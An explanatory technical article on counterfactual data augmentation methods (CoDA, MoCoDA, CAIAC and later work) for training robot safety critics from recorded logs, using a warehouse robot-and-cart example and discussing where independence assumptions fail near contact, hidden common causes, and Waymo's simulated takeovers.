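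A lucky outcome can look like skill in the log when it depended on what other people did. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return against an opponent may only mean that the opponent played badly. The same problem can arise without an opponent, since a squeeze past the cart may have ended safely because the warehouse worker stepped aside. An earlier remedy scores each action by its worst-case return instead of the recorded one, but those scores are accurate only if the transitions are deterministic.

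## How are parts of different recordings combined into new transitions?

Relabelling can put a painted zone in the robot's path, but a moving cart has to be swapped in from another recording. Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CoDA), published by Pitis and colleagues in 2020, makes such swaps and tests which parts can be swapped.

### Local causal models

CoDA requires a state that divides into *factors*, separately described parts that usually correspond to objects. In the warehouse, one factor is the robot's position and velocity, $r$, and another is the cart's, $c$. A causal graph for one step has an arrow from a factor or action to a factor's next value if changing only that factor or action could ever change that next value.

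By that standard almost everything affects everything. The robot is able to hit the cart, so the graph needs an arrow from robot to cart even if they touch once a year. A *local causal model* describes only a region $\mathcal L$ of states and actions and keeps only the arrows that matter inside it. In the region where the robot and the cart are 20 metres apart, there is no arrow between them. This is *local independence*, and it lets the transition probability split into two parts:

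$$P(r',c' \mid r,c,a) = P(r' \mid r,a)\;P(c' \mid c) \qquad \text{for } (r,c,a) \in \mathcal L.$$

Monday's recording gives a sample of $r'$ from $P(r' \mid r,a)$, and Thursday's gives a sample of $c'$ from $P(c' \mid c)$. If the combined state and action lie in $\mathcal L$, the two samples together form a sample from $P(s' \mid s,a)$, as the safety critic requires, even though nobody recorded that combination.

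The split also requires chance to affect the robot and the cart independently, which Pitis and colleagues assume. Suppose the floor was wet on some days and nobody logged it. The robot and the cart would tend to slide on the same days, and a swap could pair a sliding robot with a cart that grips.

### The algorithm step by step

CoDA represents the local graph as a *mask*, a table of ones and zeros with a row for each present factor or action and a column for each next factor. When the robot and the cart are far apart, the mask is:

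| | Robot's next state | Cart's next state |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1 | 0 |
| Cart | 0 | 1 |
| Robot's action | 1 | 0 |

To make one new transition, the algorithm goes through these steps.

1. Draw two recorded transitions and compute the mask of each from its state and action.
2. Split each transition into independent components, which are groups of factors and actions with no arrows between the groups. Here the components are the robot with its action, and the cart.
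3. Pick a component at random that both transitions have in common, such as the cart.
4. Copy the first transition and overwrite that component's present state, next state and any action with the values from the second.
5. Compute the mask of the new state and action. If the component is still independent there, keep the new transition. Otherwise discard it.

The algorithm can therefore reject a swap for two reasons. If a forklift was pushing the cart on Thursday, the cart is not an independent component of that recording and can't be swapped without the forklift. If the swap would put the cart right against the robot, the two are not independent in the combined transition, even though they were in both source recordings.

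All the masks depend only on states and actions, not on what happened next, so the acceptance test doesn't create hindsight bias. The engineers could still create it by choosing Thursday's rows because the cart swerved in them.

Pitis and colleagues point out that goal relabelling is a special case of combining parts of different recordings. Because a goal or a painted zone never affects the motion, an algorithm can replace one goal or zone with another without checking a mask.

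### Putting the cart in front of the robot

Suppose the warehouse forbids robots from driving at full speed within 2 metres of a cart, and no robot in the log did. The engineers treat the robot and the cart as independent when they are more than 1.5 metres apart. That distance may be too short, because a worker pushing the cart might react from much farther away. Positions are in metres along the aisle, and each step lasts a tenth of a second.

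| Transition | Robot | Cart | Gap after the step | Violation label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10.00 to 10.10, full speed | 30.00, parked | 19.90 | 0 |
| Thursday | 25.00, parked | 12.10 to 12.05 | 12.95 | 0 |
| Combined | 10.00 to 10.10, full speed | 12.10 to 12.05 | 1.95 | 1 |

The gap in the combined state is 2.10 metres before the step, so the new transition passes the mask test. The engineers can't copy its label from either source because the rule depends on both the robot and the cart, so they apply the rule to the combined row. This takes one line of code when the cost function is known, and the result is a violation built from two harmless recordings. In the bouncing-ball experiments below, Pitis and colleagues also assume a known reward function and apply it to the combined rows.

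If a cart from Thursday's recording is swapped into Monday's drive, labels computed from the whole trajectory are no longer valid, because the rest of Monday's drive happened without the cart in the way. One-step targets still work. CoDA can also swap longer stretches of motion, but only if the components stay independent throughout.

The same procedure yields no violations of a rule against hitting the cart, because every accepted row starts with a gap above 1.5 metres and the gap shrinks by only 15 centimetres per step. The new rows can give the critic examples of a robot and a cart heading for each other, but examples of a collision have to come from another source.

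### How many combinations there are

If the robot and the cart are independent in 100 recorded transitions, swapping their parts between transitions gives up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations, including the 100 originals. In general, $n$ transitions with $m$ independent components give up to $n^m$ combinations. Pitis and colleagues give a larger example with four moving shapes. If 80% of 2,000 transitions involve no collision, there are $1600^4$, or about 6.5 trillion, combinations. The mask test then removes combinations in which the shapes would interact.

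As with relabelling, the extra rows contain no new chance outcomes. If the cart swerved in one of the 100 recordings, it swerves in 100 of the 10,000 combinations, so the estimated chance of a swerve stays at 1% and is as uncertain as before. The swaps add coverage by training the critic on the swerve with the robot in 100 different places.

### The icy room

Each mask describes the surroundings of a single state, so two matching masks can come from places with different physics. Pitis and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms, one of them icy. The condition of the ground is constant within each room, so it causes no differences in how things move there, but it does cause differences between the rooms.

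Suppose the warehouse state has a third factor, the condition of the floor, and one room is a cold store with an icy floor. A robot in the dry aisle brakes from 1.0 to 0.8 metres per second in one step, but on ice it might only slow to 0.98. The masks for both recordings have no arrow from floor to robot, so the algorithm may take the dry transition and replace its floor with the icy one. The final check doesn't catch the mistake, because the floor is always icy near the new state and the mask there has no arrow from floor to robot either. The critic would then learn that a robot can brake as well on ice as on concrete.

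Proposition 1 in the CoDA paper gives the missing condition. Two components are independent across the union of two regions if and only if they are independent within each region *and* each component follows the same function in both:

$$f^{\mathcal L_1,i} = f^{\mathcal L_2,i}, \qquad f^{\mathcal L_1,j} = f^{\mathcal L_2,j}.$$

One direction holds because shrinking a region can only remove arrows. For the other, suppose both conditions hold but the floor still affects the robot somewhere in the union. Then there are two situations that differ only in the floor and lead to different robot motion. They can't lie in the same region, because the floor has no effect within a region. They can't lie in different regions either, because the robot follows the same function in both and that function ignores the floor. The icy room breaks the condition because braking follows a different function there.

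A CoDA swap requires the functions to match in three regions, one around each of the two sources and one around the new state. The published algorithm doesn't test whether they match. Pitis and colleagues assume the mask is enough to identify the region and leave the question to later work. The engineers could guard against a mismatch by swapping only between recordings from the same room, or by hard-coding an arrow from the floor to the robot.

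### What CoDA achieved

When nobody can write down the mask, CoDA learns it by training a transformer to predict the next state of every object. The transformer's attention weights indicate how much each prediction draws on each of the other objects. Multiplying the weights across layers and applying a threshold gives the mask's zeros and ones.

The first experiment used four shapes that bounce around a flat canvas and collide. The agent had to bring one, two, three or all four of them to fixed targets. CoDA enlarged the agent's stored data about eightfold, so roughly seven-eighths of its training data was synthetic. CoDA learned fastest on every version of the task when it used the true mask from the simulator. It was slower with the learned mask, but still ahead of the same agent without CoDA. The agent did poorly when the team trained it on whole next states predicted by the same transformer.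 Each method had only three training runs.

CoDA needs a model only to tell which objects interact, because it takes the motions themselves from recordings. A model can do this even if it can't accurately predict where the objects go.

In the second experiment, an agent learned a version of the video game Pong entirely from recorded play. The factors were the two paddles and the ball. CoDA learned the mask and the reward function from the recordings. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for different ratios of real to swapped transitions. The last column is for MBPO at a ratio of 1:1. MBPO generates transitions with an ensemble of seven dynamics models.

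| Real transitions | Real only | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:3 | 1:5 | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 43.8 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 38.4 | 18.5 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 66.6 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 62.5 | 36.6 |
| 75,000 | 43.2 | 73.4 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 46.0 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 66.4 |
| 150,000 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 84.2 | 72.6 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 77.9 |

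Swapping helped most when data were scarce. With 25,000 real transitions it more than tripled the success rate, and 50,000 transitions with swaps did slightly better than 100,000 without. The gain shrank to about ten points at the largest dataset size.

The ratio of real to swapped data mattered much less than whether any swapped data was included. Equal parts did best with the two smallest datasets and 1:3 with the next three, but many of these differences are within the standard errors, which reach five points. A ratio of 1:5 was never the best. Pitis and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the distribution of the training data. Swapped rows contain only moments when at least one component is independent of the rest, so adding more of them reduces the share of moments when the ball meets a paddle. This shift would harm a safety critic more than a Pong player, because the critic has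 to be accurate about the moments when objects meet.

Combining the two kinds of synthetic data helped only when there were few recordings. Adding one part MBPO data and three parts swapped data to each part of real data gave 46.8% at the smallest dataset size, the best result at that size, but only 78.3% at the largest, no better than real data alone.

The third experiment used simulated robots that had to push a block to a target or slide two pucks to separate targets. Training on both tasks already used hindsight goal relabelling, and adding swaps roughly halved the amount of experience needed. Pitis and colleagues wrote the mask by hand, treating the gripper and the objects as independent whenever they were more than 10 centimetres apart. The pucks have a radius of 2.5 centimetres, so this rule excludes many valid swaps. Losing that data is better than treating interacting objects as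 independent, which would add physically incorrect transitions to the training set.

They also had to delete the object's position relative to the gripper from the state. This value depends on both the object and the gripper, so it can't be assigned to either one, and after a swap it would no longer match their new positions. The warehouse engineers would have to recompute any logged "distance to cart" for the same reason.

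### Choosing which situations to create

CoDA chooses its swaps at random, and it can't separately swap factors that share a cause. Suppose the robot and the cart both obey a traffic light at a crossing. They don't affect each other, but arrows run from the light to both, so all three form one component that CoDA can only swap as a whole.

MoCoDA removes both limits by replacing the recorded motions with a learned model. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, describe three steps.

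1. Choose a distribution of states and actions. The default keeps the recorded distribution of each *parent set*, meaning the factors and actions that determine one factor's next state, and otherwise makes the combinations as random as possible. At the crossing, it would draw a light and a cart that occurred together, then a robot and action that occurred with that light.
2. Predict the next state with a dynamics model that receives the mask and calculates each factor's next state from its parents only.
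3. Label the results with the reward for the task and train an ordinary learner on them, with or without the real data.

CoDA is the version in which random swaps choose the states and recorded motions serve as the model.

The factored model needs far less data than one that treats the state as a whole. For a table of $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a standard bound for an unfactored model requires a number of samples proportional to $|S|^2|A|$. If the dynamics split into $k$ mechanisms in each of $m$ regions, the MoCoDA paper proves a bound proportional to

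$$m\,k^2\left(\frac{|S|^2|A|}{m^2}\right)^{1/k},$$

with the same logarithmic factor and the same dependence on accuracy. If the robot and the cart each have 1,000 possible states and the robot has ten actions, the first expression is $10^{13}$ and the second, with $k=2$, about 13 million. The saving comes from learning each mechanism once and using it in every combination. It applies only to combinations whose parts all occurred in the data, which is why MoCoDA preserves the distribution of each parent set and doesn't draw states completely at random.

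A critic trained on the original log often won't handle new combinations, as Pitis and colleagues explain. Two billiard balls on opposite sides of the table are independent for the next step, but whether they will collide later depends on both. A long-range forecast such as the risk of a collision therefore mixes factors that the one-step dynamics keep separate. The model can handle a new pairing of robot and cart, but the critic has to train on such pairings to learn how dangerous they are.

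The default distribution rarely generates rows in which rare events coincide. If the cart is at the crossing in 1% of the data and the robot is there in 1%, and the two are independent, both are there in 0.01% of the generated rows. The MoCoDA-U variant evens out these imbalances, while MoCoDA-P concentrates on situations relevant to the task. For a safety critic, that could mean selecting rows with a cart ahead of a fast robot. This selection is harmless because it doesn't depend on the next state.

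In the simpler of two experiments testing the method, an agent crossed a square from the bottom left to the top right. The shortest route is the diagonal, but the recordings covered only left-to-right and bottom-to-top paths along the edges. With the TD3-BC learner, the agent needed 40.0 steps on average after training on the recordings alone, 21.4 with CoDA and 20.7 with MoCoDA-U, so CoDA's plain swaps were enough for almost all of the improvement.

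This experiment also compared the generated transitions with the true dynamics. On the recorded distribution, an unfactored model had a lower squared error than the locally factored one (0.14 against 0.23, in hundredths). On MoCoDA's new combinations, the unfactored model's error rose to 0.95, compared with 0.33 for the factored model, so choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out recordings would have selected the one that was less accurate on the new combinations.

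The harder task was for a simulated robot with a long hook to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table. Every recording showed it sweeping exactly one box and leaving the other in the middle. These are the success rates in per cent for the two learners that worked at all, averaged over three runs:

| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| MoCoDA | 20.7 | 38.7 |
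| MoCoDA-P | 64.7 | 84.0 |
| MoCoDA-P with an unfactored model | 15.3 | 26.0 |

MoCoDA-P spread the positions of the two boxes roughly evenly over the places they could occupy. Choosing the situations this way more than doubled the success rate of both learners, but only with a factored model. The experiments used a mask that was provided in advance, but a warehouse log doesn't include one.

### Swapping whatever the robot cannot influence

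Learning a full mask is difficult when there are many objects. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (CAIAC) simplifies the problem by assuming that objects hardly ever affect one another and that only the robot's action matters. It then measures how much the action influences object $j$ in state $s$:

$$C^j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S'_j \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P(S'_j \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

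$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The formula compares the prediction for the object when the action is known with the average prediction over many random actions. If half the possible actions would certainly knock a cup over and the rest would certainly leave it standing, the influence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If no action can reach the cup in one step, the influence is zero.

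CAIAC computes this score for every object in every recorded state, using a learned model and 64 random actions. An object that scores below a threshold counts as outside the robot's control. The algorithm keeps the robot, its action and the objects it controls unchanged. It replaces the motion of each other object with that object's motion from another transition in which the robot didn't control it either.

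The method omits CoDA's last step, which checks the combination. The paper's reason is that the influence model was trained only on recorded states and could be wrong about new ones. The method therefore accepts a small share of impossible transitions, such as one in the warehouse that might place the cart inside the robot.

The main tests used a simulated kitchen in which people had remotely operated a robot arm. In a small version, the sliding cabinet was always open in recordings of the microwave task and always closed in recordings of the kettle task. An agent trained on these recordings alone couldn't open the microwave with the cabinet closed. When CAIAC mixed the cabinet positions across the recordings, the agent did as well on the microwave task as on the kettle task. With CoDA's learned mask, the agent opened the microwave about 20% of the time.

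In the full kitchen, the team put other objects into random positions at the start of a test. The success rates are averages over ten training runs:

| Task | CAIAC | CoDA | No augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Burner | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Slide cabinet | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Light switch | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hinge cabinet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

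The gains are very large for two tasks and small or absent for the others, mostly because of which motions were recorded. About 60% of the recordings start with the microwave, 30% with the kettle and 10% with the burner, so none contains a motion from the starting position to the remaining three objects. Swapping objects can't supply these missing motions because it only changes the scene around existing ones.

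CoDA did badly here because the transformer's attention weights were poor estimates of influence in a state with so many dimensions. They showed the action having little influence even on the arm it was moving. CoDA also hurt performance on a task of pushing two cubes. Pitis and colleagues had reported good results on a similar task, but with their hand-written 10-centimetre rule instead of the learned mask that the CAIAC team used.

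On the cube task, CAIAC made no difference with all 20,000 recorded episodes but clearly helped with a fifth of them. In another task, the robot had to lift one of four cubes. The cubes always stood in a row in the recordings but were scattered in the tests, and only CAIAC reached a high success rate.

The CAIAC paper also tests different mixing ratios in the small kitchen. Success at the microwave rose as the share of swapped data in each training batch increased to 90%. At 100%, success fell and varied widely between runs, so some real data was still necessary. The best share is much higher than in Pong, probably because the recordings contained no examples of the test situation.

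Measuring influence also requires data on unusual actions. The kitchen recordings came from skilled operators who rarely did anything unusual, so the recordings didn't show what other actions would have done. The team therefore added random motion to the model's training data. In the small kitchen, they added as much random motion as there was demonstration data. In a warehouse, collecting such data would mean driving at random near the carts. The team also chose the threshold for each method by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best task performance, which again requires running the robot.

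### Newer methods

These three papers introduced the approach, and work from 2025 and 2026 has extended it in several ways. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* cites RoCoDA, which applies counterfactual augmentation to learning from demonstrations and shares an author, Animesh Garg, with CoDA.

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, swap the parts of the state that have little causal effect on the reward. This effect is easier to estimate than a mask, but it doesn't establish that the swap is physically possible. A knee joint may not enter the reward and still affect where the foot goes next. The criterion is also risky for safety, since a cart can be irrelevant to a reward for fast delivery until there is a collision. Removing the swaps lowered the average return on all eight simulated walking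 and reaching tasks tested, but by 1% or less on four of them. The largest drop, on a one-legged hopper, was from 2,846 to 2,308, with a standard deviation of about 800 in both cases.

Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, find the mask differently, by testing whether an object would have moved differently if another object had not been there. A model trained on scenes with varying sets of objects predicts the motion with and without the other object. If removing that object lowers the probability of the recorded motion enough, they count it as an interaction. Because this test uses the recorded outcome, selecting swaps with it directly could bring back hindsight bias. They also train a second network to predict interactions from the state and action alone, which would avoid this problem. Chuck and colleagues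 use the inferred interactions to filter goal-relabelled data, not to swap parts between recordings, and this filtering made learning up to four times as efficient.

The most recent method divides a transition by stage, not by object. *FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) trains separate models for the state, the action, the next state, the reward and the end of the episode. It can then resample one stage and recompute the later ones. When it sampled ten actions for each state and kept the one with the highest estimated value, agents did better than with real data in 11 of 12 settings with mediocre recordings. Keeping the most dangerous action instead would be an obvious way to make risky transitions.

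A safety critic would need a different next-state model, though. In the walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls. Campa and colleagues leave out those final steps when they train the model, because the recorded next state comes from the simulator's reset. The model therefore has to extrapolate to predict the fall. It also outputs an average prediction, which suits nearly deterministic simulators but would average out a slip that happens one time in ten on a damp floor.

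### Task success and safety critics

All the agents in these experiments were judged on task success, speed or reward. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained a safety critic on swapped recordings and checked its risk estimates.

Good task results are weak evidence for that use. If an action leads to a violation 1% of the time, and another 1% of the swapped rows are impossible combinations that the cost function labels as violations, the critic's estimate doubles. One bad row in a hundred would hardly change how well a robot pushes a block, which is presumably why CAIAC can do without the final check. Underestimates are just as possible, if the cart passes through the robot between two rows that both look safe.

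A few studies come close. *OASIS* (2024), a method for learning safe policies from recorded data, cites CoDA and MoCoDA but reshapes the distribution of the data instead of swapping objects. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) obtains violations by simulating alternatives to an expert's behaviour. If the expert earned as much reward as the rules allow, any alternative that earns more must break a rule somewhere. The method trains a constraint function to give such alternatives a high average cost, but this doesn't identify which step broke the rule.

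Yi, He and colleagues (2026) come closest with *SWAP*, a steerable policy that helps humanoid robots avoid obstacles with their whole body. They recorded 2,356 simulated motions and computed the space that the robot's body swept through in each one. Obstacles outside that space give safe examples, and obstacles inside it give collisions. After removing implausible scenes, such as those with floating obstacles, they had 78,900 scene-motion pairs. The safe examples train the policy that proposes motions, and the collisions train a function that scores the proposals, which can be a learned critic. But the obstacles are invented, not taken from another recording, so the method relabels recorded motions by adding solid objects and doesn't combine recordings. The evaluation again measures how well the robot avoids obstacles and follows its instructions, not whether the critic's estimates are right.

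A direct test would not be difficult in a simulator. Researchers could remove every recording in which the robot and the cart come within 3 metres of each other and train a critic on transitions made by swapping parts of the remaining recordings. They could then compare the critic's estimates with the collision rates in simulations that start from the missing situations.

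## Do the independence assumptions hold when objects come close or collide?

Swapping parts of recordings works when the robot and the cart don't affect each other during a step. A collision breaks this condition, so CoDA's acceptance test rejects any swap that would end in one.

Suppose the engineers replace their 1.5-metre rule with a perfect mask, which marks an interaction only when there is one. The gap between the robot and the cart shrinks by 15 centimetres per step. If a swap starts with a gap of 20 centimetres, it ends with a gap of 5, and the test accepts it. If it starts with a gap of 5 centimetres, the cart would end up 10 centimetres inside the robot, so the test rejects it.

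The rejected swap still correctly predicts that the robot hits the cart. Neither affects the other until they touch, so each follows its recorded path up to that point. If those paths meet during the step, the real robot and cart would collide at the same moment; otherwise they would not collide. The engineers can therefore keep the row, label it a violation and discard its next state, as they did with the stack of pallets.

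The two paths also give the speed at first contact, here 1.5 metres per second, which is enough to label a rule against hitting the cart at more than walking pace. Labelling "do not knock a bin off the cart" also requires knowing how the cart moves after the impact.

### What the recorded motion still gets right

Keeping the row at first contact requires that neither party reacts before they touch and that nothing unrecorded affects both of them. Safety rules differ in how well they meet these conditions:

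| Situation | What the recorded motion gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden zone that exists only in the software | All of the motion, including inside the zone | Nothing |
| An object that does not react, such as a parked cart | The motion up to first contact, whether there is contact, and at what speed | The motion after contact |
| A person, or a vehicle with a driver | The motion until one reacts to the other | Everything from the first reaction on, which can come metres before contact |
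| A hidden cause that affects both, such as a wet floor | How each one moves on its own | How often both go wrong together, at any distance |

Even a forbidden zone can change how people move if they can see it. If engineers mark the zone with a line on the floor, workers may start walking around it, and older recordings would then no longer show how workers move there.

### People who react before contact

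A swap draws the worker's next position from $P(c' \mid c)$, which ignores the robot. Near a robot, the correct distribution is $P(c' \mid c, r, a)$, because the worker may slow down, step aside or wave the robot through. The independence assumption therefore fails once the worker notices the robot, even if they never touch.

Suppose nine out of ten workers stop when a robot comes within 3 metres, and the tenth doesn't notice and gets hit. The true risk of driving on is 0.1. The workers in the swapped rows come from recordings with no robot nearby, so all ten keep walking. One-step targets link these rows together, so the critic learns a risk of 1.

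The error can also make the robot look safer than it is. Thursday's worker may have been slowing down for a robot 4 metres away, beyond the engineers' 1.5-metre limit. If a swap moves that worker to a blind corner, the worker still slows down for the robot, even though they couldn't have seen it from there.

The engineers could accept the unresponsive worker as a cautious assumption, but it isn't the worst case, because a startled person sometimes steps into the robot's path.

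Vehicles also respond to each other without touching. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) looks for such responses by simulating a driver's plan with and without another vehicle's manoeuvre. In one scene, its system infers that a car would have slowed down if another car had continued straight ahead. The inference depends on the driver's preferences, such as keeping a certain speed and distance. A log of positions doesn't contain these preferences, and estimating them adds another source of error.

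### Hidden common causes

Distance doesn't protect against a hidden common cause. Suppose a robot and a cart head toward each other and collide only if both fail to stop in time. On dry days each fails 1% of the time, and on wet days each fails 40% of the time. One day in ten is wet, and the log doesn't say which. The true risk of a collision is

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.016.$$

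Over all days, the robot and the cart each fail 4.9% of the time. Swapping combines robots and carts from different days as if their failures were independent, so the critic estimates the probability that both fail as $0.049^2$, or about 0.0024, which is almost seven times too low. No mask can detect this dependence, because a mask depends only on the recorded state and action, neither of which includes the wet floor.

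Pitis and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur, and *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (CAIAC) makes the stronger assumption that there are no unobserved variables.

Other hidden causes push the estimate up. For example, if all traffic moves more slowly on busy days, a swap can put a fast robot from a quiet day into a busy day's crowd.

Swapping only between recordings from the same day would solve the wet-floor problem, as long as the floor stays equally wet all day. If the recordings were spread evenly over 100 days, it would also rule out 99% of the possible combinations. It wouldn't help with brief shared causes, such as a flickering lamp that dazzles the robot's camera and distracts the worker for a second.

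### Distance rules

The hand-written 10-centimetre rule of Pitis and colleagues worked for both pushing a block and sliding pucks, although the two tasks involve different dynamics.

The right distance depends on speed and step length, so the rule isn't a general safety margin. In the warehouse, a robot and a cart move 15 centimetres closer together in one step. If they start 12 centimetres apart, they would pass a 10-centimetre test and then collide within the step.

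A rule that is too cautious can also leave the critic without close-range data. This mattered little in the pushing tasks because the robot arm kept touching the objects during training, so its real experience supplied the transitions that the swaps left out. In the warehouse, the engineers' rule removes swaps below 1.5 metres, and no recorded robot came closer than 80 centimetres to a cart. The critic therefore has no data, real or swapped, for the last 80 centimetres before a collision. At the speeds above, that distance takes more than five steps to cover.

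This gap in the data also affects risk estimates for steps before the last five. Even if the engineers add rows labelled as violations at first contact, the critic has to estimate risk across the missing 80 centimetres without data, and its estimate for a robot 2 metres away depends on those values.

For a parked cart with nobody near it, the engineers could safely reduce the limit to slightly more than the distance the robot can travel in one step. Swaps would then fill almost the whole gap, and rows at first contact would fill the rest. For a worker, the limit would have to be as long as the distance at which people respond to robots, so a single limit for all objects would be either too short for people or needlessly long for carts.

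### Skipping the check

The CAIAC paper assumes that objects hardly ever affect one another, partly because recovering a full causal graph from recordings is hard and existing methods do it badly. It also argues that the assumption is realistic for many robots. Kitchen objects can hardly influence each other, and in some manufacturing processes, parts should interact only when a robot is directly controlling them.

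To check the results for the simulated kitchen, the team set the simulator to the first state of a synthetic sequence, repeated the recorded actions 50 times, and measured how well the synthetic final state agreed with the simulated ones. CAIAC's sequences mostly agreed, while most of those from CoDA's learned mask did not. This is good evidence for the kitchen, where most objects stay in one place and only open, close or switch on.

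On a task with two loose cubes, when recordings were scarce, an agent that used a learned dynamics model did worse if the team also trained the model on CAIAC's swaps. They suspect that some of the swaps were physically impossible and that the resulting errors built up over several predicted steps.

The assumption would cause more trouble in a warehouse. CAIAC draws a separate source recording for each object outside the robot's control. If the log lists a worker and the cart they are pushing as separate factors, the worker can come from Tuesday's recording and the cart from Thursday's, leaving a cart that rolls down the aisle by itself. CAIAC also loses chain reactions, such as the robot knocking a ladder into a worker, because its causal graph has no arrow between the ladder and the worker.

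CAIAC also skips CoDA's final check and so accepts some impossible transitions. These may be a small share of the whole dataset but a large share of the transitions near a hazard. Suppose swaps place the cart at random along a 50-metre aisle. The cart then lands within 1.5 metres of the robot, in front or behind, in about 6% of the rows. If all of those rows ignore the worker's reaction, 94% of the dataset is correct, but the critic has no correct synthetic rows at close range.

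An unreliable influence model is a good reason to avoid a learned check, but a geometric check doesn't need to learn from data. A program can calculate from the positions and shapes of the robot and the cart whether they overlap or would have to pass through each other. This check would handle parked carts, but not workers.

### Detecting an interaction by removing an object

A better detector could replace both the distance rule and the assumption. The removal test of Chuck and colleagues, which they call *null counterfactual interaction inference*, counts object $i$ as interacting with object $j$ in a transition if

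$$p(s'_j \mid s) \neq p(s'_j \mid s \text{ without object } i).$$

A learned model estimates both probabilities, and the method detects an interaction if the difference between their logarithms exceeds a threshold. For example, if the cart swerves left as the robot passes, and the model gives this swerve a probability of 0.4 with the robot present and 0.005 without it, the difference is $\ln 80$, or about 4.4. Chuck and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 3.5 and describe the method as quite robust to the choice.

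The main model needs examples of scenes with missing objects, but every object was always present in the simulated physical tasks. The team therefore used a simpler model to predict each object's next state from that object's own present state. If the prediction is accurate, the object is probably moving undisturbed, and the main model can train on the transition with other objects randomly hidden.

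The substitute can fail when an interaction keeps something still. For example, if a parked robot stops a cart from rolling down a ramp, the cart doesn't move, so the simple model predicts its position perfectly. The main model may then wrongly learn that the cart would stay there without the robot.

Interactions made up only 0.01% to 0.5% of the data in many of the tasks. A network trained on such data could ignore interactions and still be right almost every time. Chuck and colleagues therefore selected surprising transitions more often, so that they made up about 20% of the training samples. They also adjusted the test data so that half of it consisted of interactions. These are the error rates in per cent, with CoDA's method of reading interactions from attention weights for comparison:

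| Task | Removing an object | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5 | 28.6 |
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4 | 18.4 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 43.7 |
| Kitchen | 7.2 | 21.8 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 39.8 |

On this test, a detector that always predicted "no interaction" would be wrong 50% of the time. Using attention weights to detect interactions is not much more accurate than that for the robot arm and air hockey. Detecting them by removing an object works far better on every task.

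The error rates don't show how many interactions the method misses, because they combine misses with false alarms. Interactions make up half of the test data, so an overall error of 5.1% could mean the method misses anywhere from none to 10.2% of them. For air hockey, the upper limit is 22.6%.

With a false alarm, the engineers lose only a valid swap, but a missed interaction adds physically wrong examples to the training data. If the detector misses an interaction in a source recording, a cart that a robot pushed seems to have moved by itself, and swaps will copy that movement into other scenes. If it misses one in the combined state, the robot and the cart don't affect each other when they should.

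Even if the detector misses few interactions, its errors matter when real near-contact examples are rare. Suppose the log contains 20 near-contact transitions. Swapping produces 200 combinations in which objects would interact, and the detector catches 95% of them. The other 10 enter the training data as if the objects had not interacted. The critic then trains on 30 near-contact rows, a third of which are wrong. Those 10 errors would be only 0.001% of a million-row dataset, so an average over the whole dataset would not reveal the problem.

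More swapping increases the share of wrong rows, because the number of genuine transitions stays at 20. With 2,000 such proposals, the same detector lets through 100, and 83% of the near-contact rows are wrong. If a bin fell off the cart in half of the genuine transitions but in none of the false ones, the estimated risk falls from 0.5 to 0.33 with 10 false rows and to 0.08 with 100.

The engineers could lower the threshold, which would catch more interactions but also cause more false alarms. They could also limit how many swapped rows they accept at close range. Chuck and colleagues had less reason to worry about missed interactions, because they only filter goal-relabelled trajectories, so a miss just discards a useful trajectory.

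Their tests on physical tasks also count only contact between objects as an interaction. In principle, removing the robot from a scene could also reveal that a worker stepped aside for it. To learn this, the model would need recordings of workers with no robot around, perhaps from fixed cameras, since the robot is always present in its own logs.

### Would the other driver have braked?

In trials of self-driving cars, a trained operator behind the wheel takes over when a situation looks dangerous. The log then shows a safe outcome, but the company wants to know whether the car would have crashed on its own. The answer is a manufactured violation label, and it often depends on how another driver would have reacted.

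Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving car company Waymo simulated takeovers from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. For each one, they did the following:

1. Run the car's software from the moment of the takeover, using the recorded sensor data, and simulate where the car would have gone.
2. Replay the recorded motion of everyone else and look for positions that overlap with the simulated car.
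3. If someone overlaps, replace that person's recorded motion with the output of a model of how people avoid collisions, and check again for contact.

The paper gives an example of why the recorded motion isn't enough. The car starts to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing. If the car behind repeats its recorded motion, it drives into the back of the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

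Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers led to a simulated contact. In total there were 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones, including one in a further 65,000 miles driven without an operator. Of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag opened or would have been expected to, five were simulated.

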